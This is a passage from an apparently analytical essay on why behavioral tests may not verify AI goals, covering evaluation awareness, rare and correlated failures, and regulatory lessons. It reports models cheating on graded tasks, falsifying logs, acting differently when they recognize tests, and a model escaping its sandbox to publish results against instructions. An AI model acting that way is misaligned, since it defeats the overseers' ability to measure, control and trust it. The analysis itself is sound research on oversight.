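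Predicting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues had hypothesized that the simulation would be more accurate than simply assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. They had also expected it to be more accurate than rate estimates based on the existing tests. It was in 6 of 9 categories, but they don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcome.

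The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers may be able to fix much of this, but a regulator could not have known before release which forecast was off by a factor of 21.

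The third hypothesis, the most relevant to unknown goals, was that no new type of misbehavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or higher. An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold is based on assuming that the audit will detect any new type that appears at least ten times. A type that occurs in 0.00286 percent of conversations would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new types, the chance of missing any of them would be below 5 percent.

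There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. The one success Williams and colleagues can point to is that their method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and they acknowledge that this behavior was relatively common. The GPT-5.4 audit also examined real traffic after release, so it doesn't show what a simulation before release would have missed. Even if the audit works perfectly, a new misbehavior just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times a day in a system with a billion daily uses. Williams and colleagues also say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

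The method does reduce one common distortion, the tendency of models to recognize tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of traditional evaluations.

A regulator would also need access to suitable conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were informative for most ordinary chat failures, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. Outside evaluators can therefore use public data to check a chatbot fairly well, but not yet an agent.

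### Estimating risks that the sample doesn't show

If a failure is too rare to appear in a sample, a tester may be able to estimate its probability from what does appear. Angell and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often inputs drawn from a given distribution would make a model produce a particular output. Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the worst risk among a large number of future queries. Measuring each query's risk by repeated sampling would have taken too much computation, so they substituted the model's probability of giving one handwritten harmful answer.

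Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of each query directly. They first showed that testing one answer per query can miss harmful behavior. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most predictable answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests.

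Their method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. For a query c and k sampled answers x₁, …, x_k, the estimated risk is

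(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of giving the answer, and q is the unsafe version's. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

To predict the worst case in use, Angell and colleagues then look at how the risk varies across queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

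1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests, using 30 percent of them to predict the rest accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the rest were probably new versions of requests that also appeared in the 30 percent, which are easier to predict than requests of a new kind.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that a judge doesn't notice. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They also checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which can't confirm probabilities much smaller than 1 in 10,000. They put the risk of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 1.5 in 1,000 for one wording of a request, which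 ordinary sampling can check, but at 5 in a trillion for a slightly different wording, which is too small to check that way. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation, because a model of failures that is accurate at moderate reliability may be wrong at very high reliability.

Misgeneralized goals add a further difficulty, because the situation that triggers the failure may be rare even if the failure is common in that situation. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignores the coin because of where the coin is, not by chance on one run in 10,000. Making an unsafe version also requires examples of safe and unsafe behavior, and developers won't have those for a goal they don't suspect.

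Extreme value theory assumes that the largest future risks follow the pattern of those already in the sample. A system with a trigger condition may have almost no risk of failing until the condition appears, and then fail almost every time, so a sample without the trigger contains no pattern to extend. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, which fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress gets too high.

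Williams and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to sample more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and correct for the imbalance. This would help where developers have some idea what to look for. They concede that it would not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

### When every copy fails together

The 3/p rule assumes that test cases are independent. This assumption may not hold for copies of a model that share a goal, because they have the same weights and tend to respond to a trigger condition in the same way. If the condition appears in many places at once, perhaps because of a software update or a major news event, many copies may fail together.

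This doesn't change the average number of failures. With a failure rate of 1 in 10 million and a billion uses a day, the average is 36,500 failures a year. They could happen at a steady 100 a day, or all on the same day.

A test shows less when failures cluster in time. Suppose a trigger condition is present on one day in every thousand, at random. A tester who samples a million conversations from a two-week period has only 14 days of evidence about it, and about a 1.4 percent chance of including a day when it was present. Sampling ten million conversations from the same two weeks wouldn't improve that chance. The GPT-5.4 production sample covered about two weeks, from 12 to 26 March 2026. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehavior rates typically varied more within a release than from one release to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.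 A failure rate measured in one fortnight may therefore not hold in the next.

Engineers often protect against failures by installing several components and taking a majority vote, which works well if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs, each of which fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more programs will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is then about 1 in 100 million, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if the failures are not independent.

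Independent failures are hard to achieve even with different programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

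Copies of one AI model are more likely to fail together than separately written programs, since they differ only in their context and in the random choices they make when answering. Having three copies vote, or having one check another's work, would remove some chance errors but do little about a wrong goal that all the copies have learned. Models from different developers might share fewer failures, but the Knight and Leveson result is a good reason to measure this before relying on it.

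### Whether mass use exposes rare failures quickly

Defenders of behavior-only rules can reply that heavy use also exposes rare failures quickly. At a billion uses a day, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per use will first occur after about 15 minutes on average. A developer who monitors live traffic can therefore observe far more cases than anyone could test before release.

Developers are already building tools to find these failures in real-world use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy, then work out whether the model had done something wrong. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when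 the user might have meant only certain cells. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. Because the judges did not have a list of failures to look for, this approach is useful for finding unexpected goals.

The reply holds only if the failures are recognizable, individually minor, like missed coins in CoinRun, and occur one at a time. The spreadsheet failure was easy to recognize because the user could see the result. In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judges flagged it only because the user's pleas in the message looked like distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". A misgeneralized goal that leaves users satisfied would be harder to find this way.

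The developer also needs time to respond between the first failures and the rest. If a trigger condition reaches most copies on the same afternoon, monitoring may detect the problem within minutes and still be too late to prevent most of the failures. The developer then has to test the repaired model, and by the 3/p rule the test must be very large if the failure is rare.

A long record of successful use is good evidence of how a system behaves under the conditions in which people have used it, but that record can end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States as an example of complex software that had proved highly reliable in service. The switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

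## Failures that depend on conditions the test does not contain

A larger sample makes a rare failure more likely to appear, but only if the sample can contain the situation that causes it. Suppose that a share w of real uses have a feature that no test case has. By the 3/p rule, n tests without a failure limit the failure rate on the other uses to about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The tests set no limit for the uses with the feature, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

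(1 − w) · 3/n + w.

More testing shrinks the first term but does not change w. If 1 percent of uses have the feature, no amount of this testing can rule out a failure rate of 1 percent.

A test may lack a trigger condition for two different reasons. The testers may have left out something ordinary, such as long tasks. Or the model may act differently because it classifies the situation as a test, in which case the missing condition is the appearance of real use.

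### Conditions that are simply missing

An AI agent that orders supplies for a company might learn to avoid having its orders rejected instead of learning to buy what the company needs. While a manager checks every order, both goals lead to sensible purchases. If the company then lets the agent order without approval, nobody rejects anything, and the wrong goal no longer gives the agent a reason to buy sensibly. The tests missed this failure because they never let the agent order without approval, not because the agent concealed anything.

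A test may also lack a condition because it hasn't occurred yet. For example, a staff-scheduling system might learn to repeat last year's pattern instead of matching staff to demand. Both goals produce the same schedule until demand changes, and testers can't collect next year's data in advance.

Task length has already caused trouble in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that led it to pause internal deployment of a long-running model. It concluded that tests should match the length of the tasks a model does in real use. It also turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving a model's results on them made the model safer in production. This is a success for behavioral testing, but the tests included the right conditions because the failures had already happened.

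OpenAI also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, checking what outcome the actions were aimed at as well as whether each one was allowed. The evidence is still behavioral, but identifying that outcome is close to identifying the system's goal.

A test can lack the conditions that trigger a failure even if the model believes the situation is real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that mistakes a realistic test for a real job designing a company's security systems. The result can still mislead the developer if the model's actual job differs from the one in the test.

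Regulators can deal with many missing conditions by listing them. Nessler and colleagues want developers to define an application domain, which could specify how long tasks last and what the system may do. This works for conditions that somebody thinks of and that testers can create.

### When the model takes the situation for a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. This recognition may change how the model behaves, but it is not part of the definition of goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent has no concept of a test and still pursues the wrong goal, while a model with the intended goal might be more careful when it thinks somebody is watching.

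The two problems overlap when the wrong goal is about grading. If a grader sets the training reward, "get a good grade" and "do the task properly" can earn the same reward, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model readily cheated on graded tasks. On safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it complied with such requests when the researchers presented them as graded tasks with a visible grader.

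### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the problem as one of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence fits only one hypothesis or fits several equally well.

An *evaluation regime* E is a test procedure that shows the evaluator how a system behaves in a finite subset H_E of H, the set of all possible interaction histories. An interaction history is a sequence of inputs and responses.

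A *hypothesis* θ fully specifies how the system would act in any history. One example is the hypothesis that the system pursues a particular goal. θ assigns a probability π_θ(a | h, z) to each action a, given the history h and any other information z the system has.

The *awareness signal* Z(E) is information available to the system that is correlated with the test, such as the format of the questions. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal with I(Z; E) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. This definition is broad enough to include a system that breaks down because the format of its input has changed, even if nothing in the system represents the idea of a test.

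The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that gives each possible test result the same probability as the true hypothesis does. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under test E when P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all possible results D, where P_θ(D) is the probability of D under θ. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is in the set.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

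1. The evaluator sees behavior only in the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the system's behavior depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on all behavior in H_E but disagree somewhere outside it.

No behavioral test using E can therefore distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of any test result depends on the evaluator's inputs, the awareness signal and the system's actions in the tested histories. Those actions are the same under both hypotheses, so each result has the same probability under both, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

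The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. It doesn't require evaluation awareness. If H_E contains only CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then "get the coin" and "go right" can serve as θ and θ′ for an agent that knows nothing about tests. The theorem is best understood as a precise statement of why repeating a test doesn't help, whether the agent is aware of being tested or the test lacks the conditions that would distinguish the two goals.

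Santos-Grueiro also derives a more informative result about how much behavior can change between test and use. Let R record whether the system is in a test or in use, with equal probability, and let Z now stand for everything the system observes. If V is the largest difference between the probabilities of any behavior in the two settings, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

If a system's observations reveal nothing about whether it is in a test, its behavior can't differ between testing and deployment. But just 0.02 nats of information, out of a maximum of about 0.69, allows the rate of a behavior to differ by up to 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 point, testers would have to reduce the information 400-fold, to 0.00005 nats. The length of the system's tasks and the extent of its permissions also count as information about which setting it is in, because the system observes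 them.

A simulation illustrates the theorem. Two agents cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround the bridge, but in use the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 episodes in the test setting, there was no real difference between their failure rates, which were 0.009 and 0.008 percent. In use, the safe agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other agent failed 48 percent of the time.

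Santos-Grueiro then shows that a language model can behave conditionally in this way. He fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions described a test. The model always gave the right label on new prompts when the instructions used the wording from training. With reworded instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases. Most of that drop came from answers that contained neither label, so it isn't good evidence about how the model chooses between the two.

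The theorem doesn't show that real models are of this kind, because the example was built to have the property. It also doesn't show how likely each hypothesis in the set is. Training makes some much more probable than others, and a regulator might reasonably ignore the far-fetched ones, though "go right" would have seemed far-fetched to many people before the CoinRun experiment.

The theorem also doesn't show that tests are uninformative, as Santos-Grueiro says. Each new condition in a test can eliminate hypotheses, as moving the coin did.

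### Hubinger's conditions for trusting a test

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger examines what an evaluator has to assume before relying on a result. He distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. Checking a behavioral robustness requirement takes an alignment evaluation, because the requirement concerns what a system does by default.

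Hubinger describes four types of evaluation:

| Type of evaluation | What the evaluator has to assume | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model isn't adjusting its behavior to mislead the evaluator | Capabilities and alignment |
| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | The model doesn't hold back from actions that the training would reward | Mainly capabilities |
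| Train it on worked examples of the task, then test it | The model can't interfere with how training changes it | Essentially only capabilities |
| Assess how well people understand the model's workings | Not yet known | Possibly alignment |

Hubinger thought the third type would remain reliable until models were well beyond human ability. But training a model on a task changes what it does by default, so the result shows what the model can do, not what it would have done without the training. That leaves regulators with the first type for measuring propensities, which Hubinger considered the least trustworthy for advanced systems. An evaluator who relies on it needs some reason from outside the test to think the model isn't gaming it. Hubinger advised against making such evaluations a fixed part of regulation.

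Hubinger's argument depends on a model that recognizes tests and has a reason to mislead the evaluator. Many people doubt that training will produce such a model, although he thinks it quite likely. For ordinary goal misgeneralization, his condition that the model isn't gaming the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an evaluator can draw the wrong conclusion from testing the CoinRun agent even though the agent isn't gaming anything.

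### How often models recognize tests

An early study by Needham and colleagues (2025) measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided equally among tests and real uses of chatbots and agents. Nine models and two human reviewers then judged the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agent transcripts. On chat transcripts, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the humans.

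Humans scored 0.996 on agent transcripts, so the agent tests of the time were plainly artificial. All the models also guessed "test" too often. The study doesn't show how often models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted, and some models treated the researchers' question itself as a sign of a test. It also measured only whether models recognized tests, not whether they changed their behavior.

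*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what models write in their reasoning without being asked. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. This is broader than evaluation awareness, since a model can reason about whether someone will check its work without judging whether it is in a test.

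Part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario, it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't simply a result of writing more.

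Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario where the model faces an impossible programming task and could falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In another, where a high score on a quiz would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a third, which tests whether the model will falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.

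Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two explanations for the apparent success in the log result. The model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down. They were still working on a way to tell the two apart. This is the identifiability problem in a real model, since both explanations fit the same test results but the model could behave differently elsewhere depending on which is true.

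Reviewers found little metagaming in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its programming tool, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT replies. These figures can't be compared directly because the models differed.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave and found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of them. But a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and anyone reading its output would systematically miss this.

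Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own evidence in its 2026 Risk Report. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports the company's view that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioral tests weaker evidence of alignment. Models may also understand how people monitor them better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect. It plans to make its tests more realistic while keeping lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

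A regulator who knows that a model recognized a test still doesn't know how far the result is off. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that examine the model's internals, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

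### Models that did worse in the test

The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test, and the evidence for this is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness decreased it. But the most direct comparison of testing with real use found the opposite.

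In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared each model's success rate in the test with its success rate in real situations that called for a similar decision. According to the news site Infobae, the test was about respecting warnings, and the real situations came from anonymized Codex records.

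All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, the reasoning included a statement that the model was in a test. The same was true of 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

A model's success depended more on what it thought the test measured than on whether it recognized that it was being tested. Models succeeded 46.1 percent of the time overall, 61.3 percent when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (instructions planted in material a model reads, in order to hijack it). A model that suspects prompt injection will presumably treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it, which would be the right response in a test of prompt injection.

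These figures alone can't show that the models' guesses caused the difference, because the cases where they guessed correctly may also have been easier. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and use was also largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

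This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the score, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap. The researchers could only approximately match test cases with real ones, so the real situations may have been easier. Six models from one company are also a small sample. Even the models that guessed the purpose correctly failed in almost 39 percent of cases.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found similar evidence when it examined the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B. When the model took a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought someone was testing its boundaries. A single measure of "awareness" would combine these two cases and hide the difference.

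An informal experiment published the same month as Hsu and Arnesen's study found the more familiar effect, that a model can cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task.

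The two findings may be compatible. The added sentence told the model that the benchmark measured its behavior, which revealed that it was being tested and also hinted at the objective. A model that knows its behavior is being measured has a fairly clear idea of how to do well. In Hsu and Arnesen's test, a model that guessed the objective wrongly could do badly while trying to do well.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test result too favorable or too harsh. A regulator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed safety margin, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and the test. Results that are too harsh could also do harm, by keeping the safer of two systems off the market or encouraging developers to train models to guess what a test is for.

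### Whether realistic tests remove the problem

Defenders of behavioral testing can reply that these failures call for better tests. If a model can't distinguish a test from real use, it can't adjust its behavior to the test, and Santos-Grueiro's inequality supports this point. OpenAI's deployment simulation shows that this approach can work for chat, since a detector flagged simulated and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate.

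A model should have the same suspicions, about equally often, in tests and in real use. Tests don't need to eliminate suspicion, because the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study sometimes mistook real work for a test, so a test that suppressed all awareness would also differ from real use. Developers can measure part of the difference by comparing test results with real use after release, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly. This behavioral measurement is useful, and developers can make it without settling what the model's goal is.

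Realistic tests are harder to build for agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae reports that OpenAI found each generation of models was better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation could look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. A regulator who approved a test as realistic would therefore have to recheck it for each new model.

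*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing names and documents may therefore do little if nobody would give the model that task. Fooling one detector also doesn't prove that a test is realistic enough, because a more capable model may notice something the detector missed.

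*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing evaluation awareness during tests. It argues that policy can encourage developers to adopt these measures. A rule could reasonably require these measures without mentioning goals, and they would make behavioral evidence more reliable.

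But these measures mainly address evaluation awareness, and they don't supply conditions that are missing from the test for other reasons. Even a perfect simulation of last month's conversations will contain no week-long tasks if nobody gave the model one that month. Testers can add longer tasks once they know that people will use the model for them, but they can't easily give it real authority over a payment system or a power grid, because a failure would do real damage.

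## Failures whose first occurrence does severe or irreversible harm

Developers can learn from failures during use when each one does little damage, such as an agent missing a coin in CoinRun. But if a single failure could shut down a power grid, the regulator has to prevent the first one without an earlier example to learn from.

### Where performance rules work

Regulators in other fields have met this problem. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a 2002 workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies discussed performance-based rules, which specify only the required result. Several participants thought such rules were usually better than rules about design, but many agreed that they work well only where someone can measure actual performance.

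Factory emissions are relatively easy to regulate because they happen all the time and a monitor in the chimney can measure them. One bad day usually does limited damage, and the factory can repair its equipment before the next. Nuclear meltdowns are harder to regulate because they are too rare for regulators to measure a useful rate, and a single one can do enormous damage that later repairs don't undo.

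For rare catastrophes, the regulator therefore has to predict performance, usually with a computer model. Workshop participants pointed out that no model can simulate every scenario, and that analysts often don't know what their model leaves out. Someone building a fire model, for instance, has to assume something about how people react to an alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their models and data in ways that make their own plans look safe.

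Coglianese and colleagues suggest that design standards, which specify how to build something, might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. The risk from AI may be high, but it is hard to argue that existing technology is known to work well, since no training method reliably produces the intended goal. Some participants also warned that a design standard can be a "fig leaf" that hides how little anyone knows about the safety it achieves.

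Regulators can combine the two approaches. US rules require passenger trains to be designed so that parts of the cars absorb the force of a crash, and they also set how much force those parts must absorb in crash tests. Little evidence shows which approach works best. Coglianese and colleagues looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none, so the workshop's conclusions are informed opinion.

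### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the change was meant to make the building sector more innovative and efficient. Many of the buildings built afterward leaked.

*Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives estimates of the cost of New Zealand's leaky homes that range from NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 percent of the country's annual output, to NZ$33 billion, which assumes 110,000 homes at an average of $300,000 each. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) note in *Weathertight buildings* that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based legislation.

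Rot inside a wall develops slowly, so an inspector can approve a building years before the damage shows. Meanwhile, builders can repeat the same mistake in thousands of other buildings. New Zealand's building code had been in force for about 11 years when the country replaced its building regulation regime in 2004.

The code set a reasonable standard, but the evidence available at approval didn't show which buildings would meet it. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code by saying that "not one leaky building complied" with it. This may well be true, because a leaky wall can hardly satisfy a requirement to keep water out, but it is a poor defense of a regime that approved those buildings without the evidence to tell whether they would comply.

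May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found accountability gaps in results-based regulation of building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power plants. New Zealand kept a performance-based approach in its 2004 regime but made it more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

The comparison with AI is limited because owners can usually repair or replace a leaky house, even if doing so is expensive. An AI system might cause harm that can't be undone, and it might also resist attempts to correct it.

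### Why a failure rate hides severity

Consider two systems that each fail once in a million uses. Every failure of System A costs 1,000. System B's failures usually cost 1,000 too, but one in a thousand costs a billion. The expected loss per use is

A: 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.001

B: 10⁻⁶ × (0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.

System B's expected harm is about a thousand times as great, but a rule that limits only the failure rate does not distinguish between the two systems. A test probably wouldn't either. In three million uses, each system would fail about three times, and the chance that any of B's failures would be severe is only about 0.3 percent. By the 3/p rule, testers would need about three billion uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing a severe failure.

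Defenders of behavior-only rules can reply that a rule can weight failures by severity. Suppose a regulator allows an expected loss of at most L per use from failures that cost C each. Their probability must then be at most L/C, so the developer needs about

n ≈ 3C/L

tests without a severe failure. With a limit of 0.01 and a cost of a billion, that is 300 billion tests. Weighting by severity gives the regulator a better standard, but the evidence becomes harder to collect in proportion to the damage. An expected loss also treats one loss of a billion as equal to a million losses of 1,000, which is a mistake if nobody can reverse or pay for the large one.

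The reply is stronger if testers look for a step that comes before the disaster. Coglianese and colleagues mention that an aviation rule can require enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly, rather than only requiring airlines to prevent crash injuries. Suppose every severe failure of System B begins when the system leaves the computer environment it is supposed to stay in, which happens once in a million uses. Three million tests would then probably reveal the problem. This could make a behavioral rule practical if testers know which step to look for and take it seriously when they see it.

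### How skill could make rare failures worse

A system that competently pursues a wrong goal could cause losses like System B's, but nobody has measured how losses from misgeneralized goals are distributed.

An unskilled system often stops when it meets an obstacle, as Shah and colleagues' agent did when it got stuck with its view upside down. A skilled system with the wrong goal may find a way past the obstacle. In most situations, the damage would still be small because the system has little access, little time or no reason to depart from the intended task. In the few situations where it has the access, the time and a reason, the damage would depend on how much it was able to do. Safeguards that stop accidents may also be inadequate against a system that keeps looking for a way around them.

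A wrong goal could plausibly produce a few very large losses among many small ones, but a regulator can't assume that it would. Skill prevents many accidents, and plenty of wrong goals, such as collecting too many keys in a game, are harmless however well a system pursues them. Incompetent systems can also cause disasters with one bad command.

### The case for relying on early warnings

Regulators may not have to wait for a severe failure to learn of a dangerous tendency. AI systems become more capable over time, so the tendency should first appear in a system too weak to do much harm with it. That system's failures would be clumsy and easy to see, and developers could correct the problem before building a stronger system. Limits on what a system can access would also cap the harm it could do, whatever its goal.

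OpenAI's paused long-horizon model is the best recent example in favor of this view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, while only a limited group was using the model under monitoring, staff noticed problems that the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then followed the benchmark's instructions.

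OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added new monitoring. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but the replay covered only known problems, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behavior.

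The same case shows that a dangerous tendency can go unnoticed in weaker systems, which makes it risky to rely on warnings. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of the sandbox. An observer could have taken this for obedience, but the models may just have lacked the persistence or skill to get out.

OpenAI also couldn't take back what the model had published. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the technique, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. This did no harm because the technique was for training a small language model efficiently, but spreading something dangerous would have.

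### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder test of the early-warning view. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet.

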